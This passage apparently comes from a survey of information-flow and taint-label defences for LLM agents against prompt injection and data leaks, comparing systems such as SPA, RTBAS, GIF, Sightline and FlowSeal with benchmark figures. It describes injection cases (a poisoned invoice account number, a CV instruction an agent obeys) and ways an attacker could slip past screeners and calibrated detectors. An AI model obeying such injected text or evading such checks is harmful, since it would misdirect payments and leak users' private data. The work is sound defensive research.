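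The attack success rate depends heavily on that review. Almost no attacks succeeded in simulations where the user refused every request that showed the attacker's action. When the user approved everything, 3.4% to 4.8% of the attacks on ReplanInject succeeded. Given how people respond to approval requests, real users would probably fall in between.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a lighter version of the same idea that doesn't need a permanent second model. An agent can start a temporary copy of itself to read untrusted data. The copy becomes tainted and returns only an answer in a fixed format, while the original keeps its old label. A hijacked copy can still pick a false answer from the permitted ones, so somebody has to decide separately whether to trust the answer.

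### Checking the whole plan before the first action

A compiler can limit how far the label on an if-statement spreads because it sees the whole program in advance, whereas an ordinary agent has no program to examine. The agent in *SPA*, also called SPA, writes one. For each request, its main model produces a complete plan before any tool runs, and it sees none of the results. The plan can contain six kinds of step:

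- load a stored result
- call a tool
- ask the quarantined model to process some text
- show something to the user
- choose between two branches
- repeat some steps for each item in a list

A checker then goes through the plan in order and works out the label each value will have, using labels that the people deploying the agent have assigned to each tool's inputs and outputs. Steps inside a branch also inherit the label of the condition, and the checker restores the earlier label when the branch ends. If a tool call would break the policy, SPA refuses the entire plan. The main model gets no second attempt, so an attacker can't use a series of refusals to steer it towards a plan that passes.

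Suppose Alex asks SPA to move Thursday's meeting if the supplier has emailed about a delay, and then to send the team its weekly report. The checker treats the report as trusted because it comes after the branch and doesn't use the email. But the decision to move the meeting depends on the email, so if the calendar tool requires trusted input, SPA refuses the whole plan. Alex would then have to ask for the report separately.

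SPA handles memory in a similar way. It stores each result with its label and a description of what the result is and which request produced it. When the user makes another request, the main model sees only the description. If the new plan uses the stored result, the program loads it with its original label. A stored result therefore restricts only the steps that depend on it, not the whole session.

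*SPA* gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, and on Tuesday to pay it. An attacker has put their own account number in the invoice. The plan to pay looks correct, and the main model has never read the invoice, but the money would go to the attacker. SPA refuses the payment because the account number is untrusted, and it would refuse to pay a genuine invoice for the same reason.

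FIDES would have let this payment through under the policy used in its own tests. For actions such as payments, Costa and colleagues checked only the label on the decision to call the tool, not the labels on the arguments. FIDES could therefore pay an account number from a hidden invoice as long as its main model hadn't read the invoice. This looser policy and the use of different models probably account for some of the difference between FIDES's scores and SPA's.

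The tests of SPA used a small OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-nano. They covered AgentDojo's 97 tasks and a new version that splits each task into a series of requests, so that later ones need the results of earlier ones. Each version also included 949 runs with an attacker.

| | Without label checks | With label checks |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests: tasks completed | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Single requests: attacks that succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% |
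| Linked requests: tasks completed | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| Linked requests: attacks that succeeded | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Stored results reused when available | 95.4% | 89.9% |

The 0.2% is about two runs, and both seem to be scoring errors, because *SPA* mentions two runs that were scored as successes even though the agent had refused the plan.

On single requests, the label checks stopped four attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The benchmark isn't a good test of the checks, because its attacks are mainly hidden instructions, which have little effect on an agent that finishes planning before it reads anything. The checks are meant for attacks like the false account number, and *SPA* recommends developing tests for these.

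Hiding stored values from the main model reduced completion much less. With the label checks off, showing it the values raised the completion rate on linked requests only from 62.5% to 65.9%.

The checks stopped about 53% of the runs on single requests, typically because a plan passed untrusted output to a tool that required trusted input. SPA refuses in these cases. If it asked for approval instead, the user would get at least one approval request in each of those runs, so planning ahead doesn't remove the approval burden when ordinary work depends on outside data.

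### Dividing the work among several agents

Another way to keep untrusted data out of an agent's context is to divide the work among several agents, each with its own context. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to test how effective this can be.

In the simulator, a task is a set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others. The simulator assigns the calls to agents at random and marks some calls as sensitive, meaning that they bring in a restrictive label. An agent picks up the label when it makes a sensitive call or receives a message that carries the label, and then keeps it permanently. If two agents have no direct link, a labeled message between them passes through other agents, which also pick up the label.

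The measure of lost utility is the share of calls that introduce the restrictive label or run under it:

loss = restricted calls ÷ all calls

Gregory and colleagues compare each network with an ideal one for the same task, which has a direct link wherever one agent needs another's result and no other links. The difference in loss between the two is the *excess loss*, which a better network could have avoided.

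Suppose agent A reads an email from a stranger and passes a detail to agent C, which places an order. Agent B then books a train and a hotel, neither of which is related to the email. If A can reach C directly, two of the four calls are restricted, a loss of 50%. If the message has to go through B, all four are restricted, an excess loss of 50 percentage points.

The main experiments used 1,000 randomly generated tasks of 20 calls each. The nine networks were a mesh (every agent linked to every other), a ring, a star with a central coordinator, a hierarchy and five random networks. With five agents doing the work, networks with higher density (the share of possible links that exist) almost always lost less, and the rank correlation between density and loss was −0.96.

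The correlation measures only how the networks rank, and the differences between them were modest. With four sensitive calls per task, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring. The mesh had none, because no message had to pass through a third agent. The simulator's rules also largely determine the direction of the result, since messages pass through fewer intermediaries in a denser network.

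Adding agents also reduced the loss, because each new context separates some calls from the rest. But somebody has to monitor the links between agents. A mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, so five agents have 10 links and 20 have 190. A ring of 20 agents has only 20 links, but messages often have to pass through several agents.

Giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents also helped in every network. For example, a company might let only one agent read financial records. But this grouping helped the ideal network more than it helped the networks that lacked some of the direct links, so the excess loss in those networks rose.

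None of these changes can remove the loss entirely, because a call that needs the output of a sensitive call must also receive its label, however the agents are arranged. Under the simulator's rules, a task with ten sensitive calls out of 20 would still have roughly 70% of its calls restricted, even if every call had its own agent and every necessary link existed. The restricted calls would be the ten sensitive ones and roughly four others that depend on them directly or indirectly.

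Gregory and colleagues simulated tasks as random graphs, without running a language model or using records of real work. Real tasks may have far fewer sensitive calls, or may group them more naturally. The loss isn't a count of approval requests, because many restricted calls, such as reading another web page, wouldn't need approval. The simulator leaves out hidden variables and short answers. An agent that forwards a hidden variable without reading it could keep its own context free of untrusted data, so the simulation probably overstates the loss for agents that combine separate contexts with hiding.

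## Can labels follow only the data that influenced an action?

Labels can follow only the data that influenced an action if the program removes all other data and runs the model again. The new output can depend only on the remaining data, so it needs only that data's labels. The program can instead estimate which data mattered and drop the other labels without removing any data. This takes less computation, but the estimate can miss data that influenced the action.

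Either way, selective labels help only with overpropagation, not with actions such as the lamington order that really do depend on untrusted data.

### How finely can a program label data?

The simplest design keeps one label for the whole context. A program can instead label each message, each field within a message, each stored variable, or even each token (the model's basic unit of text, usually a word or part of a word). For example, Zhong and colleagues would mark an email's subject line and body as untrusted because anyone can write instructions there, but might trust the sender field because it has to follow a strict format.

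*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests assigning labels along existing boundaries, such as those between messages, or labelling web text by the site it came from. Tokens are a poor basis for labels because a token doesn't show which neighbouring tokens should share its label.

A model reads all its inputs together, so labeling them more finely doesn't by itself make the output's label finer. Vassena and colleagues proved in 2019 that, in conventional programs, one label per computation can be as expressive as a label on every value, provided the program runs sensitive steps in separate compartments so that reading a secret in one step doesn't raise the label on the others. An agent can get the same separation with separate model calls, as it does when it hides untrusted data in variables. A single call contains no code to divide, so the program needs another way to determine which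 inputs influenced the output.

### Finding a smaller context that gives the same answer

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for a less restricted set of documents that would have led to much the same answer. In one example, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A trusted search result says 8.4 million, and an untrusted one says around 8 million.

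1. The model reads both results and answers "8.4 million".
2. The program tries a less restrictive label, "trusted", and sets aside every document that this label doesn't permit. Only the trusted result remains.
3. The program calculates how likely the model would be to give its original answer from the remaining documents. If the answer has become much less likely, the program keeps the old label. Otherwise it accepts the new one and tries any labels that are less restrictive still.
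4. The model answers again from the reduced set. The program returns this second answer with the new label and discards the first.

The comparison in step 3 uses *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives to each token of the answer. The reduced set passes if

perplexity with the reduced set − perplexity with everything ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance chosen in advance. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the average probability with both results is 0.8, which gives a perplexity of 1.25. If the probability falls to 0.7 without the untrusted result, perplexity rises to 1.43 and the reduced set passes. If it falls to 0.5, perplexity rises to 2 and the answer stays untrusted.

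Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. They wrote 40 conversations in which an assistant searched the web, emails or a calendar. In 20 of them, the answer didn't need the untrusted results. The method found the trusted label in 17 of those 20 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in only 9 with the smaller model and 16 with the larger one.

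News articles were harder. Of 3,465 questions about pairs of trusted and untrusted articles, 647 could be answered without the untrusted one. The smaller model relaxed the label in 57% of these cases and the larger one in 39%. About a fifth of all the labels the program relaxed belonged to articles that were needed for the correct answer. In such cases, the second answer is still safe to label as trusted, because the model wrote it without seeing the untrusted article, but it may be wrong.

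The amount of extra computation depends on the labels. With only "trusted" and "untrusted", the program needs one extra scoring pass and at most one new answer. If every document has its own label, the number of combinations doubles with each document. In one test with 14 such documents, the search found exactly the right combination, out of 16,384, for 86% of the questions. Zhong and colleagues estimate 16 to 64 extra model calls for four to six levels of label, but that is closer to a worst case, since a search along a single scale needs to try each level only once.

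An attacker can also stop the labels from relaxing by adding distracting text that changes the model's answer. The user would then get the approval requests that the method was supposed to prevent.

### Choosing the relevant text first

In RTBAS, which Zhong and colleagues built in 2025, a *screener* decides before each tool call which parts of the context matter for that call. RTBAS joins the labels of those parts and masks everything in the context whose label the joined label doesn't cover. The main model then chooses the tool call from what remains, and RTBAS asks the user for approval only if the call breaks the policy.

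Suppose the context contains the lamington recipe and an unrelated email from a stranger, both untrusted. When the user asks for a reminder to bake on Saturday, the screener should mark only the user's request as relevant. The program then masks the recipe and the email, and the reminder needs no approval. But the agent needs the recipe to order the ingredients. The joined label then becomes untrusted, so the program masks neither text. This label is correct, because untrusted text could have influenced the order, but masking no longer protects the agent from the stranger's email, which the model can now read.

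Zhong and colleagues tried two screeners:

- **A model as judge.** The program puts numbered markers around each part of the context, and a language model lists the parts that the next step needs.
- **Attention scores.** Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens as it writes new ones. The main model drafts its next output, and a small open model then processes the context and the draft. The program weights its attention to each part by how sensitive the output is to that attention, and a small neural network turns the scores into a yes or no. The network learned from 40 AgentDojo cases and was right 81% of the time in testing.

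On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the main model, RTBAS blocked every attack that broke the policy in 629 test cases. It did not track one possible injection because the text containing it was written by the user and counted as trusted. Under attack, RTBAS completed about 1% fewer tasks than an undefended agent with the judge and 3% fewer with attention scores. Without attacks, it completed 10% and 7.4% fewer. The tests blocked suspicious calls instead of asking a user, whose approval could have let some of these tasks finish. Completion fell most on messaging tasks, to 22% with the judge and 33% with attention scores, because many of them depend on outside websites.

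The 37 privacy test cases show more directly how many approval requests the screeners save.

| Method | Cases with an unnecessary request | Cases where a necessary request was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 11 | 0 |
| RTBAS with a judge | 3 | 4 |
| RTBAS with attention scores | 6 | 4 |
| Mask all private data | 0 | 19 |

When RTBAS fails to request approval, it has usually masked private data that the task needed, so the likely result is a failed task rather than a leak. In 70% of cases, the judge identified exactly which kinds of private data a call revealed. The screener based on attention scores did so in 57.3%, barely better than assuming that every call revealed everything. On banking tasks, both screeners roughly doubled the time and money needed to run the agent.

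### What does masking guarantee?

Zhong and colleagues argue that a screener's mistakes can't compromise security, and Siddiqui and colleagues make a similar claim about their regenerated answers. They are right about the text the model reads in its final run. If an injection causes the judge to classify it as irrelevant, the program masks it.

The claim doesn't account for the choice of what to mask, which can depend on tainted data. Suppose Alex asks an agent to confirm Thursday's meeting unless the supplier has reported a delay. The supplier has emailed to report one, but a stranger has also emailed to say that nothing in the inbox concerns the meeting. If the judge accepts the stranger's statement, the program masks both emails, and the agent may confirm the meeting because it can't see the supplier's report. The action counts as trusted and needs no approval, even though the stranger's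 email caused it.

Comparing answers doesn't fully solve this problem. If the stranger's email persuades the model to ignore the supplier, the model's original answer is to confirm the meeting. It gives the same answer without the emails, so the program removes the taint.

This is an implicit flow, like the one in Fenton's program, and it gives the attacker much less control than an ordinary injection. The attacker can't put a new recipient or bank account into the masked context. With two labels, they can only choose between the action the model would take from trusted data alone and an action that carries the untrusted label, which conveys at most one bit per step. More labels would allow more bits, and the attacker may get another choice at every step. A secret document can leak in the same way if its contents determine whether the agent sends a public message.

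Fixing the label in advance closes this gap. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that if the output's required label is already known, a program can skip the search and show the model only the documents that label permits, whatever they contain. They compare this to *secure multi-execution*, a 2010 technique that runs a program once for each security level and gives each run only the data allowed at that level.

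In Alex's case, a run limited to trusted data would exclude the supplier's email. No outsider could influence the decision, but the agent might confirm the meeting whether or not there was a delay. An action can therefore satisfy the guarantee about who can influence it and still be wrong.

### Estimating influence without removing anything

The most direct way to measure a piece of data's influence is to run the model again without it, and *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) treats this as the reference test. The test needs many more runs as the number of items grows. With two items, the paper's set-up needs eight extra answers per original answer, and items that matter only in combination need further runs. In an agent's run, removing a tool's result can also change the task itself.

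Removing one item at a time also fails when two items contain the same information. If two emails report the same delay, deleting either one changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding two extra copies of a value to a prompt. It measured how often a method ranked an input the model had used above one it hadn't, so guessing would score 50%. With the copies added, the one-at-a-time test's score fell from 93–97%, depending on the model, to 54–69%.

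*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, June 2026) instead estimates influence from the model's internal calculations. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. *GIF* measures a passage's influence by how much the next output token Y would reveal about a little random noise U if that noise were added to the passage's embeddings. This measure is the mutual information I(U; Y), which is zero if the noise has no effect on the output.

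Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large model, so GIF uses an approximation:

GIF(τ) = ½ log det(Id + τM), where M = JᵀWᵀFWJ and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here τ is the variance of the noise and Id is the identity matrix. J describes how the model's internal state responds to small changes in the passage, and W converts that state into a score for each possible next token. The vector p contains the resulting probabilities, and F measures how easily they shift.

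Štorek and colleagues call the estimate *locally sound*, which means that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF(τ) + o(τ) as τ → 0

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ, so for very small changes, GIF can underestimate the influence by only a negligible amount. The proof, done in the proof checker Lean, assumes that the model responds smoothly to small changes around the given prompt.

In one example, a hiring agent reads a CV containing an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and obeys it. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence to the instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the context.

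The proof doesn't cover large changes, such as replacing one sentence with another. Xu and colleagues give a small example where this matters. Suppose an email sets a number u, and the model chooses between "move", with a score of 20u, and "keep", with a score of 0. If u is 1, the model chooses "move" with a probability p that is almost exactly 1. GIF's M is then 20² × p(1 − p), or about 0.0000008, so the email seems to have no influence. But if u had been −1, the model would almost certainly have chosen "keep". The email determined the decision, and GIF missed it because the model was very confident.

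Such confidence is common. In a fifth of the outputs that Xu and colleagues collected from the model Qwen3-8B, the alternative tokens had a combined probability below 1% on average. On the most confident fifth of outputs across four models, their stronger version of GIF ranked inputs the model had used above inputs it had not used between 63% and 75% of the time.

Štorek and colleagues nevertheless report that GIF caught nearly all the relevant flows on three agent benchmarks. This doesn't show how many labels GIF could remove, since a method that flags everything also catches every relevant flow. When a small model decided which flagged flows to release, GIF matched or beat GPT-5.5 used as a judge, at up to 81 times lower cost. Estimates from small models also carried over to models up to 200 times larger, which matters because the developers of closed models don't expose the internal calculations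 GIF needs.

### Can calibration limit the misses?

Sightline, the tool that Xu and colleagues released in November 2026, estimates influence from attention. They proved that a small change in an input can reach the output of a standard language model only through attention. They also proved that an input can determine the output even when it receives almost no attention, so low attention doesn't make it safe to drop that input's label.

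Sightline therefore relies on a statistical limit on how often it drops labels from inputs the model used. A classifier scores how likely it is that the model used each input, and the program drops labels from inputs that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, Xu and colleagues score a sample of inputs that the model is known to have used. With 999 such inputs and a permitted miss rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A new input that the model used is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000.

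On prompts from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects, this removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model, and missed about 1% of the real flows. But only 12–14% of the labels were unnecessary, because the models had used most of their inputs. Programmers choose the inputs to such prompts for a purpose, so an agent's accumulated context probably contains more unused text.

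Xu and colleagues also replayed 120 steps from a Qwen3-8B agent under attack on AgentDojo, this time allowing a 5% miss rate. Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels. Under a policy that blocked consequential actions with an untrusted label, none of the 34 attack calls got through. With so few attacks, the true rate at which they get through could still be as high as about 8%.

The statistical limit also assumes that new inputs resemble the sample, and an attacker has an incentive to write inputs that don't. The replayed attacks came from a standard benchmark, so they don't show how Sightline would perform on text designed to evade it. A miss is most dangerous when the program drops the label but leaves the text in place.

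It might be safer to use GIF or Sightline to choose what to mask, as RTBAS does with attention scores. A miss would then remove text the agent needed, and the remaining risk would come from the attacker's influence over the choice. Sightline takes only 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, but the agent would also have to run the main model again on the masked context.

### Tracing influence after the fact

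*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, April 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which audits an agent's log after the agent has acted. It builds a graph of how data moved through tools and memory, including between sessions. For each consequential action, it compares the action's content with earlier untrusted text to find copied or reworded material. If it finds none, it replaces the suspected source with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still have taken the action. This second test can detect implicit flows.

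Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios that they built from 20 agent frameworks. About 92% of the flows it reported were real, and it found 93.5% of all the real flows. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

The comparison is not a fair test of FIDES as a defence. FIDES is meant to stop an action whenever untrusted data might have influenced it, so it raises false alarms by design, and these lower its score here. Cai and colleagues also designed the scenarios around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint is built to detect. They treat FIDES as losing track of labels between sessions, although the rules that Costa and colleagues proposed cover stored data.

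NeuroTaint's results are all measurements, and there is no proof that it finds every flow. Missing 6.5% of flows may be acceptable in an audit, because the audit can still help a company find out what went wrong. But an audit can't recall an email the agent has already sent, and users still have to decide whether each reported flow was harmful.

### Labels that record degrees of influence

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing yes-or-no labels with labels that record how much information an output carries about each source. The hiring recommendation's label might then show 82 bits from the instruction in the CV and 27 from the employer's criteria. A company could allow slight untrusted influence on a calendar entry but not on a payment. The paper offers this as an untested direction for research.

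GIF could measure influence in bits, but someone would still have to decide how much influence is too much. The bits measure how detectable a small change to a passage is in the output, not how many decisions an attacker can control or how harmful those decisions are.

Small influences can also accumulate. A limit of one bit per action would allow 20 bits of influence over 20 actions. If the program instead adds up the influence over a whole session, the total never falls, so a long enough session may exceed any fixed limit even if untrusted data had very little influence on each action.

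## When can a label be removed, and who decides?

The taint label on the lamington order is correct, so better tracking won't remove it. The agent can place the order without asking for approval of the purchase only if something else, such as a rule or an earlier decision by the user, has already established that the shopping list is acceptable. Removing a label this way is safe if an attacker can't influence the decision. That is hard to ensure for anything as open-ended as a whole email.

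Changing an integrity label is a different decision from changing a confidentiality label. *Endorsement* relabels untrusted data as trusted. If Alex confirms that a supplier's email about a delay is genuine, the agent can move Thursday's meeting as though Alex had reported the delay. *Declassification* relaxes a confidentiality label to let more people read the data. If Alex lets the agent send Marco the quarterly sales figures, Alex declassifies them for Marco.

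### Four questions about a release

Many ordinary programs have to release some secret information to be useful. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the policies for doing so by four questions:

- What does the program release? It might publish the average salary in a company but no individual salaries.
- Who controls the release? In some systems each label names an owner, and only the owner can relax it.
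- Where in the system does it happen? If every release has to go through one component, no other part of the system can leak anything.
- When can it happen? A seller might release a software key only after the buyer has paid.

Settling one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a shop's policy might let it record up to four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase. The policy limits what the shop releases but not who chooses the digits, so an attacker who can ask for different digits each time can collect all 16 in four purchases.

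### Keeping the attacker out of the decision

In 2001, Zdancewic and Myers proposed a condition called *robustness*, which mainly concerns who controls a release. An attacker must not be able to influence whether the program releases information, or which information it releases. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate it with a short program, which amounts to this:

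```
if x is true: y = declassify(z)
```

Here z is secret and anyone can read y. An attacker who can change x controls whether the release happens, and one who can copy some other secret into z controls what is released. The release is robust only if the attacker can do neither.

Suppose Alex tells an agent to send Marco the sales figures once the board has approved them. The board's approval corresponds to x, and the file with the figures corresponds to z. If the agent accepts an emailed claim of approval from anyone, a stranger can trigger the release. If a stranger can replace the file with another confidential document, the agent sends Marco that document instead.

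When a system is robust, an attacker who interferes with it learns no more than one who only watches. Its designers can therefore check that it releases the right things when nobody interferes, without considering every possible attack. The either-or rule applies the same idea to agents by letting them release confidential data only from a trusted context.

Strict robustness also rules out some useful programs. A password checker tells people whether their guess was right, so anyone who types a guess influences what the program reveals about the password. Myers and colleagues therefore allow a program to endorse some untrusted input and then use it to decide what to release. This weaker guarantee, which they call *qualified robustness*, doesn't cover what an attacker achieves by choosing the endorsed values, so the protection depends on which values the program endorses.

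### One endorsement or ten approvals

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent that extends FIDES. When its main model needs to read a hidden variable, Prudentia can first ask the user to endorse the contents. If the user agrees, the program relabels the text as trusted, and the context stays trusted after the model reads it.

Their example is a harmless email with a to-do list of ten items, each of which needs a consequential action. If the agent asks the user to endorse the email and the user does, it completes all ten items without asking again. Without the endorsement, it has to ask for approval ten times.

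The number of requests saved depends on how many consequential actions follow. Both routes need one request if there is a single action, but asking for an endorsement adds an unnecessary request if there are none, as when the user only wants a summary. Prudentia therefore chooses between the two routes each time. Before it opens a variable, it is meant to call a planning tool that requires it to explain why it needs the contents and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.

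Endorsing the email is a bigger decision than any of the ten approvals. Suppose one item on Alex's list says to pay the caterer's latest invoice. An approval request for the payment could show the amount and the account number, but Alex has to endorse the email before the agent has worked these out. If an attacker has added an eleventh item, separate approvals would give it its own request, which Alex could refuse. With an endorsement, the extra item is one line in a longer text, and Alex may not see it at all if the attacker has hidden it from human readers.

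The endorsed email also stays in the context, where it can influence later actions unrelated to the list. Priya's sales figures keep their confidentiality label, but under the either-or rule the agent may send them to people who aren't on the list, because the context still counts as trusted. If the email asked for the figures to go to an outside auditor, the agent could send them without further approval.

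People who approve routine requests often stop reading them, so none of this makes ten approvals the safer choice in practice. The tests of Prudentia can't show which choice is safer, because they involved no attacker and no real users.

### Releasing secrets one message at a time

Prudentia can't ask its user to declassify anything. Kolluri and colleagues left this out on purpose, because whether private information should be released often depends heavily on the situation. They think a person can judge that better from a particular tool call than from a general request to lift the label. If Alex declassified Priya's email to answer Marco, the agent could later quote the figures to anyone else it wrote to.

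The same argument partly applies to endorsement. A supplier is a good source on its own delays but not on which account Alex should pay, so whether to trust its email also depends on what the agent does next. But Alex can at least check whether an email is genuine before knowing how the agent will use it, whereas whether the sales figures may go out depends on who receives them.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a much narrower kind of release, in which a person allows one agent to send one exact message to one recipient. The permission specifies the versions of the data that went into the message and lapses if any of them change. It can be used only once, and the labels on the original data stay the same. Permission to send a secret also doesn't make untrusted data trusted.

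A release this narrow gives an attacker very little to exploit, but it saves no approvals, since the next message with the same figures needs its own approval. The to-do list saves nine approvals because its endorsement is broad.

### Releasing a value instead of a whole text

A program can avoid some of this trade-off by endorsing a short value taken from a text rather than the text itself. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers emails and puts a category, such as "general", in the subject line. The category comes from an untrusted email, but the email tool accepts only trusted subject lines. A quarantined model reads the email and suggests a category. The program then matches the suggestion to a fixed list and endorses the result.

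If there are eight categories, whoever wrote the email controls at most three bits of the subject line. They can get the email into the wrong category but can't add their own words. The path of one file in a project with 5,000 files carries about 12 bits. A text of 100 lower-case letters and spaces can carry up to 475 bits, which is plenty of room for instructions.

Garby and colleagues wrote the example in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. A program can remove an untrusted label only with an explicit "endorse" instruction, so a reviewer can find every removal. They contrast this with FIDES, which allows an exception for short answers. They argue that someone examining a FIDES run can't tell an intended exception from a real leak.

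They also proved that endorsing a value leaves its confidentiality label intact and doesn't weaken the protection of secrets, apart from what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. They checked the proof in Lean. But the result is about labels, and an agent's policy can still ignore a confidentiality label when the context is trusted, as the either-or rule does.

Their test agent shows the risk of endorsing free text. Its model writes a complete program for each task before it sees any outside data, and can include endorsements in that program. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, allowing endorsements raised the number of completed runs from 30 to 36 out of 48 with one model and from 26 to 31 with another. The 48 runs covered only 16 tasks, so these gains are within the margin of error. But three of the tasks require the agent to act on the contents of a file, which it can't do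 without an endorsement.

Out of 1,296 runs with an attacker, two attacks succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The model had decided in advance to endorse whatever the file said. The attacker therefore couldn't influence the decision to endorse but could choose what the agent endorsed, which meets only half of the robustness condition.

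*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) also restricts where a released value can go. Suppose a coding agent reads an automated test log to find which file caused a failure. An attacker may have written parts of the log.

1. The model proposes a file path from the log. The path is still untrusted.
2. Trusted code converts the path to a standard form and checks it against the project's files and the policy.
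3. If the path passes, the code issues a *typed release*, which lets the path fill the file-path field of a particular action and nothing else.

The same log can't choose the tool or mark a change as approved. The agent may quote a line from it in a comment, but the line remains untrusted, and any agent that later reads the comment has to treat it that way. (Santos-Grueiro calls the trusted code a declassifier, although it raises trust rather than revealing secrets.)

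The check confirms only that the path is valid, so an attacker could still point the agent to the wrong file among those the policy permits. Software patches are harder because they can't be reduced to a short value. Trusted code instead works out exactly what a patch would change and authorises only that change, without checking whether it is a good idea.

In 400 test runs with coding agents, no action went ahead without the required authorisation, and the agents completed the task safely in 231. In the other 169, either the program couldn't interpret the model's output (73 runs), the program didn't authorise the proposed change (61), or the change went ahead but didn't solve the task (35).

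### Endorsing values without a person

A typed release limits the form of a value, but a false value, such as a lookalike email address, can have the same form as the true one. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) addresses this by checking the value itself. Its agent, SA-CUA, operates a computer by viewing the screen, clicking and typing. The agent's main model receives only the trusted parts of the screen, and a quarantined model processes the rest.

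Suppose the user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. The name comes from a stranger, so the main model can't see it yet. A component that hasn't seen the name works out from trusted sources what the answer should be, as a single value, a short list or a pattern. Ordinary code then checks the name against that answer. If they match, the program relabels the name as trusted and shows it to the main model.

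Different values need to be checked against different sources. For example, the program checks an email recipient against the user's contact book, and it splits a shell command and checks each piece. In every case, the untrusted value can only match or fail to match. Seip and colleagues present this as robustness applied to endorsement. They argue that asking a second model whether the package looks right wouldn't meet the condition, because an attacker can choose a package name designed to persuade that model.

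The table compares SA-CUA with an unprotected agent, both using the model Qwen3.8-27B. An attack counts as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs.

| Tasks | Unprotected: completed | Unprotected: attacks succeeded | SA-CUA: completed | SA-CUA: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in text the agent needn't read (42) | 82% | 5% | 89% | 0% |
| Attack posing as a step in the task (65) | 95% | 46% | 86% | 0% |
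| Attack replacing a value the task needs (78) | 53% | 44% | 51% | 0% |
| No attack, general computer use (36) | 58% | – | 31% | – |
| No attack, websites (99) | 91% | – | 51% | – |

SA-CUA stopped every attack and completed nearly as many of the attacked tasks as the unprotected agent. But when there was no attack, it completed only a little over half as many tasks as the unprotected agent, partly because several of those tasks involved acting on information it couldn't verify. With another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, its successful runs used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent's, or 4.2 times with caching.

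The checks are only as reliable as their sources. SA-CUA treats GitHub as a reference even though anyone can publish there, because the agent has no other way to confirm some values. The user also has to list trusted websites and contacts before the task starts, so people still make trust decisions.

For some tasks, the program has nothing to check against. If the user says "follow the instructions on screen", untrusted text defines the whole task. SA-CUA screens for such requests before it starts and asks the user to be more specific. A request to find and buy a laptop that meets some condition can fail later, because the seller's description is often the only evidence of whether the laptop qualifies.

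The to-do list would fail for the same reason, since the email is the only source for its ten items. The lamington order is more promising because a model that knows a lamington's ingredients could confirm the cocoa and coconut and reject an expensive extra, but that model would hardly need the recipe.

### Letting a model check outgoing messages

Protecting confidentiality involves checking whether a message reveals a secret in different words, which simple comparisons can't do. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, use a model for this check. In their scenarios, a personal assistant holds someone's private records, and an outsider tries to talk it into revealing them. In one, the assistant knows a man's diagnosis, and his former wife wants to find it out.

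The FlowSeal defence intercepts every attempt by the agent to write to or share with someone else. It lets messages to approved recipients through and stops messages to blocked ones. For any other recipient, it sends the proposed message and the relevant private records to a separate model called the content checker. The checker doesn't see the conversation, so the outsider can't influence it directly. It returns only SAFE or BLOCKED. If it blocks a message, the agent can ask the owner of the records for permission.

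SAFE means that the message contains nothing derived from the records. In that case, the checker has corrected an overpropagated label without releasing a secret. Only the owner can agree to release a secret.

Shim and colleagues tested what the checker contributes by replacing it with fixed answers. In the attacks shown here, the outsider disguised the request as joint work on a shared document.

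| Content checker | Private items leaked under attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The second row shows the results when a system relies on labels alone and nobody answers its requests for permission. The agents couldn't complete anything, because every recipient in these tests was unknown and the simulated owners ignored every request. The checker made the labels usable without letting much more through.

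In a separate test, the owners wanted to share their records and agreed whenever an agent asked. Agents with FlowSeal asked an average of 0.71 times per run, compared with 0.92 to 1.01 for agents with other defences. But the FlowSeal agents passed on only 33% of the information the owners had agreed to share, compared with 61% to 86% for the others. Shim and colleagues trace the shortfall to agents that didn't ask, so some of the reduction in requests came from leaving useful work undone.

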